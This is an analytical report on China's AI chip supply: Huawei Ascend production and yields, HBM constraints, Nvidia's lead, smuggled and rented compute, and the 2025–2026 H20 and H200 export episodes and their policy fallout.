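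Epoch AI's approach makes sense only if memory runs out before SMIC's processor dies do. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, supports that assumption. It put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, in a scenario where Ascend dies needed 20,000 at most. A shortage of memory would explain why Huawei's accelerators appear to use so little of SMIC's capacity.

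Epoch AI assumes that SMIC makes the Ascend 950 with its newest process, N+3, whose yields TechInsights judged too low for data-centre chips. Huawei seems to have compensated by shrinking each die from about 665 square millimetres to 400. If defects land at random and 70% of N+3 phone dies work (Epoch AI's illustrative figure), the smaller die would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. If yields are worse than that and a shortage of dies limits production before anything else does, Epoch AI's totals are upper limits.

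### A hundredfold gap in 2028

For later years, Epoch AI considers what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, since the foreign stockpile will probably run out in 2026. It splits Nvidia's lead into two parts: how much more usable HBM Nvidia has, and how much more computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. Multiplying them gives the total lead:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

2028: 11 × 9.1 ≈ 100

Chinese memory makers will quickly narrow the gap in memory as CXMT expands, but by then Nvidia will be selling much faster chips that do far more arithmetic per gigabyte. Nvidia's lead in memory will shrink to about a seventh of its size, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte will more than triple, so its overall lead will only halve.

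The estimated lead of nearly 200 times in 2026 is larger than Epoch AI's estimate of 25 times for the same year because it excludes most of Huawei's chips. The table compares the two kinds of estimate in H100-equivalents.

| Year | Memory Huawei uses | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | All sources | 880,000 | 23 million | about 25x |
| 2026 | Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | 23 million | nearly 200x |
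| 2028 | Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | nearly 100 million | about 100x |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | 11 million | nearly 100 million | about 9x |

The multiplication is correct, but several of the assumptions behind it matter a great deal.

The figure of 9.1 depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but reports range from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte. At one terabyte per chip, the same amount of HBM would supply a quarter as many chips. If Nvidia put all its HBM into Rubin Ultra, its advantage per gigabyte would fall to about 2.3 and its total lead to about 25 times with one terabyte per chip, while the lead would be more than 130 times with 192 gigabytes. Epoch AI allows for much of this uncertainty, and says the lead is above 20 times even at the extremes of its ranges.

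"Chinese HBM only" also understates what China can make by itself. It excludes the 750,000 950PRs, although CXMT could supply their memory. Including them raises Huawei's 2026 output to about 500,000 H100-equivalents and cuts Nvidia's lead to 46 times. Huawei's published plans don't indicate that later chips will keep using slower memory, but Huawei could change those plans if HBM stays scarce.

For 2026, Epoch AI also assumes that CXMT will not reach 30,000 HBM wafers a month until December, and that turning a wafer into a finished chip takes five months. Together, these assumptions cut Huawei's estimated output of chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. They seem reasonable given how new CXMT is to HBM, and they matter less for 2028.

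Nvidia and Huawei each supply only part of their country's total. Google's chips, which it designs with the American company Broadcom, added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the whole year.

### Huawei's plans up to 2031

Epoch AI's main production estimates end in 2028, but Epoch AI also gives a rough scenario for 2030, in which China's memory makers process two million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year, still only 12–18% of Nvidia's projected output in 2028. China would have to increase the number of wafers it uses for HBM more than fivefold in two years.

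Huawei's roadmap runs to 2031, but it covers chip designs, not production volumes. In September 2026 the company brought parts of it forward. It now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations of Ascend chips, up from the fourfold improvement the earlier version implied. Part of the gain comes from faster low-precision arithmetic, which a measure of 8-bit performance may not fully capture. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, account for the new plans and still expect Huawei to be about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

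Huawei's longer-term plan relies on LogicFolding, its name for stacking processor dies to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei is using it first in phone chips, from 2026, and plans its first stacked Ascend chip for 2030. By 2031 it hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process. Large dies are harder to stack because fewer of them work. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone dies work but only 12% of dies the size of a large AI processor do, so the chance that two untested large dies both work is under 2%. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack much denser dies in 2028.

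### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

When McGuire published his forecasts in December 2025, outsiders disagreed about how many chips Huawei was making. Two later estimates make it possible to check his forecasts.

| Estimate for 2025 | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | AI chips made by China | 200,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | Finished Huawei AI chips | 200,000–300,000 |
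| People familiar with Huawei's plans | Finished AI chips | 300,000–400,000 |
| McGuire, median case | Ascend 910Cs produced | 400,000 |
| McGuire, high case | Ascend 910Cs produced | 800,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ascend chips produced | 800,000 |
| IDC, 2026 | Huawei accelerator cards shipped in China | 812,000 |

McGuire described his high case as very aggressive, and it turned out to be about right for the number of chips. For computing power it was slightly too high, because Huawei also made some of the weaker 910Bs. Epoch AI counts 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs from late 2024 and 2025 together. If the 110,000 chips from late 2024 were all 910Bs, Huawei's output in 2025 was

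610,000 × 0.76 + 190,000 × 0.38 ≈ 536,000 H100-equivalents

McGuire's high case comes to 608,000 by the same method, and his median case to 304,000.

The Commerce Department's figure appears to be a quarter of the true number for Huawei alone, and an eighth of the number for all Chinese suppliers. But officials may have been counting only chips with processor dies made in Chinese factories. Most of Huawei's accelerators that year still used TSMC dies, so the estimate could have been roughly right for Chinese manufacturing but a poor guide to how many chips Chinese companies could buy.

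SemiAnalysis seems to have misjudged Huawei's memory supply rather than its die production. According to McGuire, it thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish few chips because HBM was short. Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.5 million dies would be enough for 750,000 chips, which is close to the number Huawei shipped. Huawei evidently finished more chips with stockpiled and smuggled HBM than SemiAnalysis expected.

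McGuire's forecasts of Huawei's position relative to Nvidia were more accurate. In his high case for 2026, Huawei would make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and Epoch AI now estimates just under 4%. He also correctly concluded from Huawei's roadmap that its 2026 chips would be slower than the 910C. His median case of one million chips for 2026 again looks too low, since Huawei shipped more than half that number by June. The controls left Huawei far behind Nvidia, as McGuire argued, but Huawei made many more chips than most observers thought possible.

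### The largest Chinese sites

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it operates about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. These figures imply that Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI expects all of 2026's Ascend chips to provide.

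Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity at Horinger, since nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips there. They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use, and assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. Their estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

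The four finished AI buildings at Huawei's Horinger site have an estimated 286 megawatts of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, gives 216 megawatts for the same four once the last one opens in December 2026. The difference comes from empty racks. Operators in the area reportedly fill about 76% of their racks, and 76% of 286 is about 217. The entry projects 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, after a fifth building opens with Ascend 950s.

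Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Two better-publicised projects sound larger, one of which is Sugon's cluster, with room for more than 100,000 accelerator cards. If it held 100,000 Hygon chips, which average 0.17 H100-equivalents each on ChinaTalk's figures, it would supply about 17,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a fifth of Horinger's total. With the same number of 910Cs, it would supply 76,000. Both figures assume that Sugon has filled the cluster, which is doubtful.

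The AI developer Z.ai has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips, and switched on part of it (James 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). Z.ai almost certainly doesn't have enough chips to fill it. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, a full gigawatt would take about 475,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's expected output for 2026. The article also mentions clusters of 10,000 chips. If those chips were 910Cs, each cluster would be equivalent to 7,600 H100s.

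China is much shorter of chips than of data centres to house them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China for all kinds of computing, over 40% of the 56 gigawatts in the United States. But Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States.

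### Running models and training them

Chinese companies mostly use domestic chips for inference. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, which takes the most computing power, a model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reported in June that domestic chips were widely used for inference, but that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them, though more labs were experimenting with doing so.

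Inference is easier than pre-training because operators can divide it into many small, separate tasks. If one group of chips fails, the others can keep serving users. Pre-training needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can delay the rest. In 2025 ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman.

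DeepSeek has had more success using Huawei's Ascend chips for inference than for training. According to Epoch AI, it tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a training run, and went back to Nvidia. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

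Reports that a model "runs on Chinese chips" can therefore mean quite different things.

| Model | Developer | Reported use of Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Spark 3.5, January 2024 | iFLYTEK | All training |
| Spark X1, 2025 | iFLYTEK | All training |
| R2 | DeepSeek | Attempted training, not completed |
| One-trillion-parameter model | Meituan | Training, stage not specified |
| V4.1 Flash, 2026 | DeepSeek | Inference for some live traffic |

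Meituan, best known for food delivery, makes the most ambitious of these claims. It says it trained its model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, examines whether this is technically plausible. A rough calculation suggests that the number of chips is not the problem. If they were 910Cs and achieved 30% of their peak speed, the cluster would perform

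50,000 × 752 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 100 days. Keeping 50,000 chips working together for that long is the harder part, as DeepSeek's experience shows. If Meituan did all its pre-training on domestic chips, its model is better evidence of progress than any number of inference deployments.

Huawei's software should gradually improve with more use, just as Chinese etching machines have. But Epoch AI says this process is at an early stage and that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can.

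### Imported, smuggled and rented chips

Foreign chips probably still supply most of China's AI computing power. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk added up every source it could identify, including chips outside China that Chinese companies use over the internet.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
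| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Chinese chips supply about a third of the total by this estimate. A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the computing power needed to train and run Chinese models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both calculations are uncertain enough that it could be a coincidence.

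Legal imports are the best-documented source because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. About 1.5 million H20s make up nearly half of the total, so this row understates how useful the imports are for inference.

Estimates of smuggling are much rougher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first started with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips described in indictments and news investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to reach about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each might sell, and gave about 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI thinks investigators have found about a quarter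 of all smuggling, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

Trade statistics support the view that smuggling is substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In the largest American smuggling case, $2.5 billion of servers contained about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, though some of these chips may also be counted in the other evidence of smuggling.

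Replacing ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling with Epoch AI's raises the total to about 3.05 million H100-equivalents, of which imported, smuggled and rented chips provide about 2.15 million, or 70%. Without the rented chips, which are not in China, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million. That is about 9% of the 20 million it gives for the leading chip designers' worldwide sales, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate that about 10% of the world's AI computing power is in China.

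Rented computing power is the largest source in ChinaTalk's estimate and the hardest to measure, since cloud companies don't say how much of their capacity Chinese customers use. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, where ByteDance uses a large Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. These data centres often have newer chips than Chinese companies can legally import. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same building. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may matter more.

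The US rule of November 2026 puts some of this supply at risk, and domestic production could not quickly make up for losing all of it. Replacing 1,026,000 H100-equivalents would take about two million Ascend 950s, a third more than all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

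## Whether selling American chips would slow the drive

Chinese companies could replace lost rented computing power by buying American chips. Washington has reopened that trade twice since October 2022, for the H20 in July 2025 and for the H200 in December 2025. If American sales weaken the drive for self-reliance, as the dependence view predicts, then after at least one of those dates Beijing should have pushed less hard for domestic chips or Chinese designers should have lost orders.

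The two episodes are the closest thing to a test, but a rough one. Washington loosened its rules on chips but kept those on chipmaking equipment, so Beijing had as much reason as before to support its toolmakers. The openings were also brief. Nvidia shipped the H200 to China for less than five months, while a company planning a data centre has to consider which chips it will be able to buy in three years.

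### The H20: licences without orders

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, about a tenth of its revenue. It had planned to ship another $2.5 billion but could not after Washington imposed a licence requirement that month, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll*.

Washington relented in July. But on 27 August, Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had shipped no H20s under the new licences, although some Chinese customers had held licences for weeks. (Nvidia's financial years run almost a year ahead of the calendar.) Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia thought it could ship $2–5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical issues eased.

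Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from using Nvidia's H20, citing security concerns, according to Quartz. In November 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). H20 sales for the quarter were about $50 million, according to a summary of the same call, *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. That was roughly 1% of the figure six months earlier.

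Politics is the more convincing of Kress's two explanations. Competitors usually win customers gradually, and Huawei could not have made enough chips to win nearly all of Nvidia's customers in six months. Beijing also became stricter while the licences were available, reportedly issuing its order on state-funded data centres that November.

A cautious buyer might have turned down the H20 even without prompting from officials, though. It was a deliberately weakened chip, and the US government had cut off sales and restored them within three months.

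### The H200: a slow start and a sudden stop

The H200 was a much better offer than the H20, with nearly seven times its total processing performance. President Trump approved its sale to China in December 2025 in return for 25% of the proceeds. By late February 2026, the US government had licensed small quantities, but Nvidia had earned nothing from them (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China*).

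Sales also depended on China allowing the imports. On a later earnings call, quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*, Kress said Nvidia did not know whether it would. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, but there was no visible change in policy. At the end of June, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* described Beijing's public position on the H200 as unclear and reported that Nvidia had still not sold any there. Chinese universities and large technology companies wanted the chip, partly for research.

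Nvidia then shipped its first H200s to China in the quarter to 26 July, and they made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the following quarter. Chinese officials must have allowed at least some imports by then, though outsiders have to infer the policy from the sales.

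On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia would ship no more licensed Hopper products to China and that its forecast included no revenue from them, as Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reported. (Hopper is the chip family that includes the H20 and H200.)

| Nvidia's quarter (approximate months) | US rules | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | H20 unrestricted until April | $4.6 billion of H20s |
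| May–July 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | No H20s |
| August–October 2025 | H20 licences available | About $50 million of H20s |
| November 2025–January 2026 | H200 approved in principle | No H200s |
| February–April 2026 | H200 licences available | No H200s |
| May–July 2026 | H200 licences available | Under $0.9 billion of H200s |
| August–October 2026 | H200 licences available | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips |

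The last row complicates the common claim that Beijing simply refused American chips. For Nvidia $2.4 billion was a small sum, about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. For China it was not. If the chips were all H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each, Nvidia delivered

$2.4 billion ÷ $30,000 = 80,000 chips

or about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei supplied roughly 340,000 in the first half of 2026, or 170,000 a quarter. The licensed chips therefore added nearly half as much computing power as Huawei did in an average quarter.

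Chinese suppliers did not noticeably lose orders in that quarter, though on the dependence view they should lose them when Nvidia can sell. The combined revenue of Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and MetaX doubled in July to September compared with a year earlier, and Huawei put off selling its accelerators abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home. Domestic factories were already short of capacity, so customers seem to have bought H200s in addition to Chinese chips, not instead of them. One quarter is too short to rule out a later effect, because companies often order months before delivery.

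These sales also change the estimate of what the controls cost China. Replacing the three million H200s in McGuire's example would have taken five million extra Ascend 910Cs. Actual sales in the two quarters were under $3.3 billion, or at most 110,000 chips at the same assumed price. Replacing those would take

110,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 183,000

extra 910Cs. But this is not a measure of how many H200s China would buy in an open market. The first American licences covered only small amounts, and sales were growing quickly when they stopped.

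Nvidia stopped shipping even though it still had American approval, so the licensing rules alone do not explain the halt. Chinese officials may have blocked the sales again, or Nvidia may have decided that the sales were not worth the political risk in Washington. The reason matters for judging Beijing's intentions, but it makes little difference to a Chinese company that had planned around the H200.

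### What IDC's 678,000 Nvidia chips were

IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped to China in the first half of 2026. Almost none of these can have been licensed H200s, so the count is compatible with the statement that Nvidia had sold no H200s there by late June. Even if Nvidia had delivered its whole first batch of H200s before the end of June, and had charged only $10,000 a chip, that would have been fewer than 89,000 chips. Ifeng notes that IDC did not say whether its count included the newer B200 and B300.

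The same mismatch appears in 2025. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 990,000 accelerators in China in the second half of that year, when its official H20 sales had almost stopped.

Old stock could explain part of this. Server makers and distributors may have bought H20s before April 2025 and delivered them to customers much later. But from the start of 2025 to June 2026, IDC counted

2,200,000 + 678,000 ≈ 2,880,000

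ChinaTalk estimates that China legally imported only about 1.5 million H20s in total. If that estimate and IDC's count of Nvidia accelerators are both right, at least 1.4 million of the units IDC counted were something else. Some were probably smuggled. Others may have been cheaper Nvidia workstation or gaming cards that buyers put in servers, which Nvidia might not record as data-centre sales.

The 678,000 Nvidia chips may have been mostly powerful smuggled ones, which would mean Chinese companies were still going to great trouble and expense to get Nvidia's best products. But if they were mostly leftover H20s and cheaper cards, Nvidia's 34% share largely reflects old stock and will shrink as that stock runs out.

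The second reading is more likely for most of the units. If all 678,000 were B300s, they would equal about 1.7 million H100s in computing power, more than the top of Epoch AI's range for all chips smuggled into China through 2025. But a smaller number of smuggled B300s could still provide most of the computing power. A breakdown by model would show which reading is correct and whether IDC's count can be used as evidence of what Chinese buyers prefer.

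### The Megaspeed allegations and Huang's return

Nvidia announced the halt during a crisis over its ties to China. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation into possible export-control violations involving Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

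US officials also reportedly suspect that Chinese intelligence recruited a former Megaspeed executive to press Nvidia to make its best chips more available to China. Beijing calls this unsubstantiated, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion.

The diversion allegation is more relevant to whether American sales could slow self-reliance. If it is true, some Chinese buyers wanted Nvidia's chips enough to bypass both the American licensing system and Beijing's import approvals. That would be evidence of strong demand, but chips were scarce, and the buyers may have had no Chinese alternative.

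Huang resigned in the second week of November over his ties to the former executive. The board turned down his first offer to return, but after Trump called for his reinstatement, it voted unanimously on 23 November to bring him back. Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence Huang had broken the law. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with the export controls. Nvidia is giving independent directors oversight of export controls and looking for a head of compliance, who will answer to a board committee, according to GeekRadar's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues* (2026).

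His return gives Nvidia back its most effective advocate for selling to China, since both the H20 and H200 approvals followed his lobbying. But he will find it harder to win a third approval. Several congressional Democrats demanded an immediate halt to exports of advanced AI chips to China in a letter, according to *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* (Chan Ho-him, Associated Press, 2026). The Senate's version of a defence bill would let Congress review licences for such sales. Shaoyu Yuan of New York University told Chan that nobody in Washington wanted to be seen loosening the controls. House Democrats also want records of how officials handled the Megaspeed case, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026).

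Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of inventing spy stories as a pretext for technology restrictions. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, said the fallout would add urgency to Beijing's plans for a domestic supply chain, which was already a strategic priority. Pak (2026) reported in *How Jensen Huang's return as NVIDIA's CEO is going over in China* that Huang's return met a mixed reaction in China while Beijing considered whether it wanted Nvidia's chips at all.

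### After the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new US rule on remote access took effect. Trump appeared to distinguish between limiting the most sophisticated chips and continuing to sell less advanced ones (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). This is essentially the dependence view, and it could allow sales of the H200. But the two leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

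Before the meeting, senior US officials had said they did not expect China to retaliate if Washington closed loopholes in its chip controls. China's Commerce Ministry has since threatened countermeasures over the new rule. China could, for example, reinstate its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Its suspension of that ban was due to expire in late November. The two governments also have until 10 January to extend their trade truce. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called the meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect it to change America's basic choice to compete with China.

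At the end of November, Washington still allowed H200 sales, but Nvidia was not making any. On 30 November, the Trump administration made the trade look even less attractive by warning US companies that complying with American law while doing business in China was becoming riskier (PBS News' *Trump administration issues new warning to U.S. companies about risks in China* (2026)).

### Two readings of Beijing's reluctance

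Beijing's drive to build its own chip industry did not slow when the US allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. During the H20 episode, officials steered buyers away from Nvidia, and while the H200 was available, the government published a five-year plan that put chips first.

One view is that China's drive for self-reliance no longer depends on US policy. China had this goal before the controls, and it now has companies, investment funds and local governments with a stake in reaching it. Brady Wang of the research firm Counterpoint said in June that China's strategy was unlikely to change whether or not Nvidia could sell there. He Hui of Omdia, another research firm, said China now believed it could supply itself.

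The other reading is that Beijing stopped trusting American supply after years of controls. Huawei lost access to its foundry in 2020. In 2025 Washington restricted sales of the H20, then allowed them again within a few months. Then, within two days in November 2026, Washington restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad and Nvidia stopped selling them the H200.

The quality of Chinese chips is not enough to explain the reluctance. Huawei's Ascend 950 series has only about half the H200's speed at 8-bit arithmetic, though the 950DT comes fairly close on memory bandwidth. Some analysts consider the series roughly comparable to the H200, which is generous. A buyer choosing purely on performance would normally take the H200, especially for training.

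On either reading, selling American chips over the next year or two would give Chinese companies more computing power without persuading Beijing to stop building its own industry. The readings differ about the past and the longer term. If Beijing would have pursued self-reliance this hard anyway, the controls deserve little of the blame for China's chip industry. If the controls created the distrust, they bear some responsibility, and lifting them would not undo that distrust quickly, though reliable sales over many years might.

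Beijing's behaviour in late 2026 suggests that it still wanted American chips. It let in a substantial number of H200s and objected when Washington restricted access to rented ones. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said that stopping further export controls was very important for China. But a government with a fixed goal of self-reliance could still want foreign chips as a stopgap while its factories expand. The sales therefore suggest that China still needs American chips, but they do not show why it is determined to replace them.

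### What would tell them apart

The most useful evidence would be what private Chinese companies buy when they can choose freely. Suppose a company needs 100,000 accelerators, both Nvidia and Huawei have them in stock, and officials express no preference. If it bought only from Nvidia, that would suggest that companies do not share Beijing's distrust and that official pressure accounts for most domestic orders. If it bought 30,000 from Huawei despite getting less performance for the money, it would be protecting itself against another cut-off, as expected if companies do share that distrust.

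No such case has yet occurred on a large scale. Renting abroad comes closest, because Beijing's orders on domestic chips do not apply to a data centre in Malaysia. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get slightly more computing power from renting abroad than from Chinese-made chips. The demand was important enough that the November rule extended licensing to five more countries, a step meant to keep Chinese customers out of data centres there, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). This demand is good evidence that Chinese companies still like American hardware, but weaker evidence that they prefer it to Huawei's, since Huawei has few chips to spare for foreign data centres.

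Comparing products would help explain why Beijing wants self-reliance. If the cause is distrust of American supply, officials should push hardest for domestic versions of goods that Washington has restricted or threatened to restrict. If they push equally hard for domestic versions of goods whose American supply has never been in doubt, the drive would probably continue even without that distrust. The reported equipment rule for new factories suggests the second explanation, because it most affects factories that can still buy foreign machines. But officials might also fear that Washington will restrict those machines next, so this evidence is not decisive.

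The conditions China places on imports would also help explain the drive. If officials approve H200s only when Chinese chips are unavailable, and cut the quota as Huawei's output grows, they are treating American supply as temporary however reliable it becomes. Distrust of that supply would be the better explanation if they approved more after a year without American reversals. Testing this would require Washington to leave its rules unchanged for a year, which it has not done since 2022.
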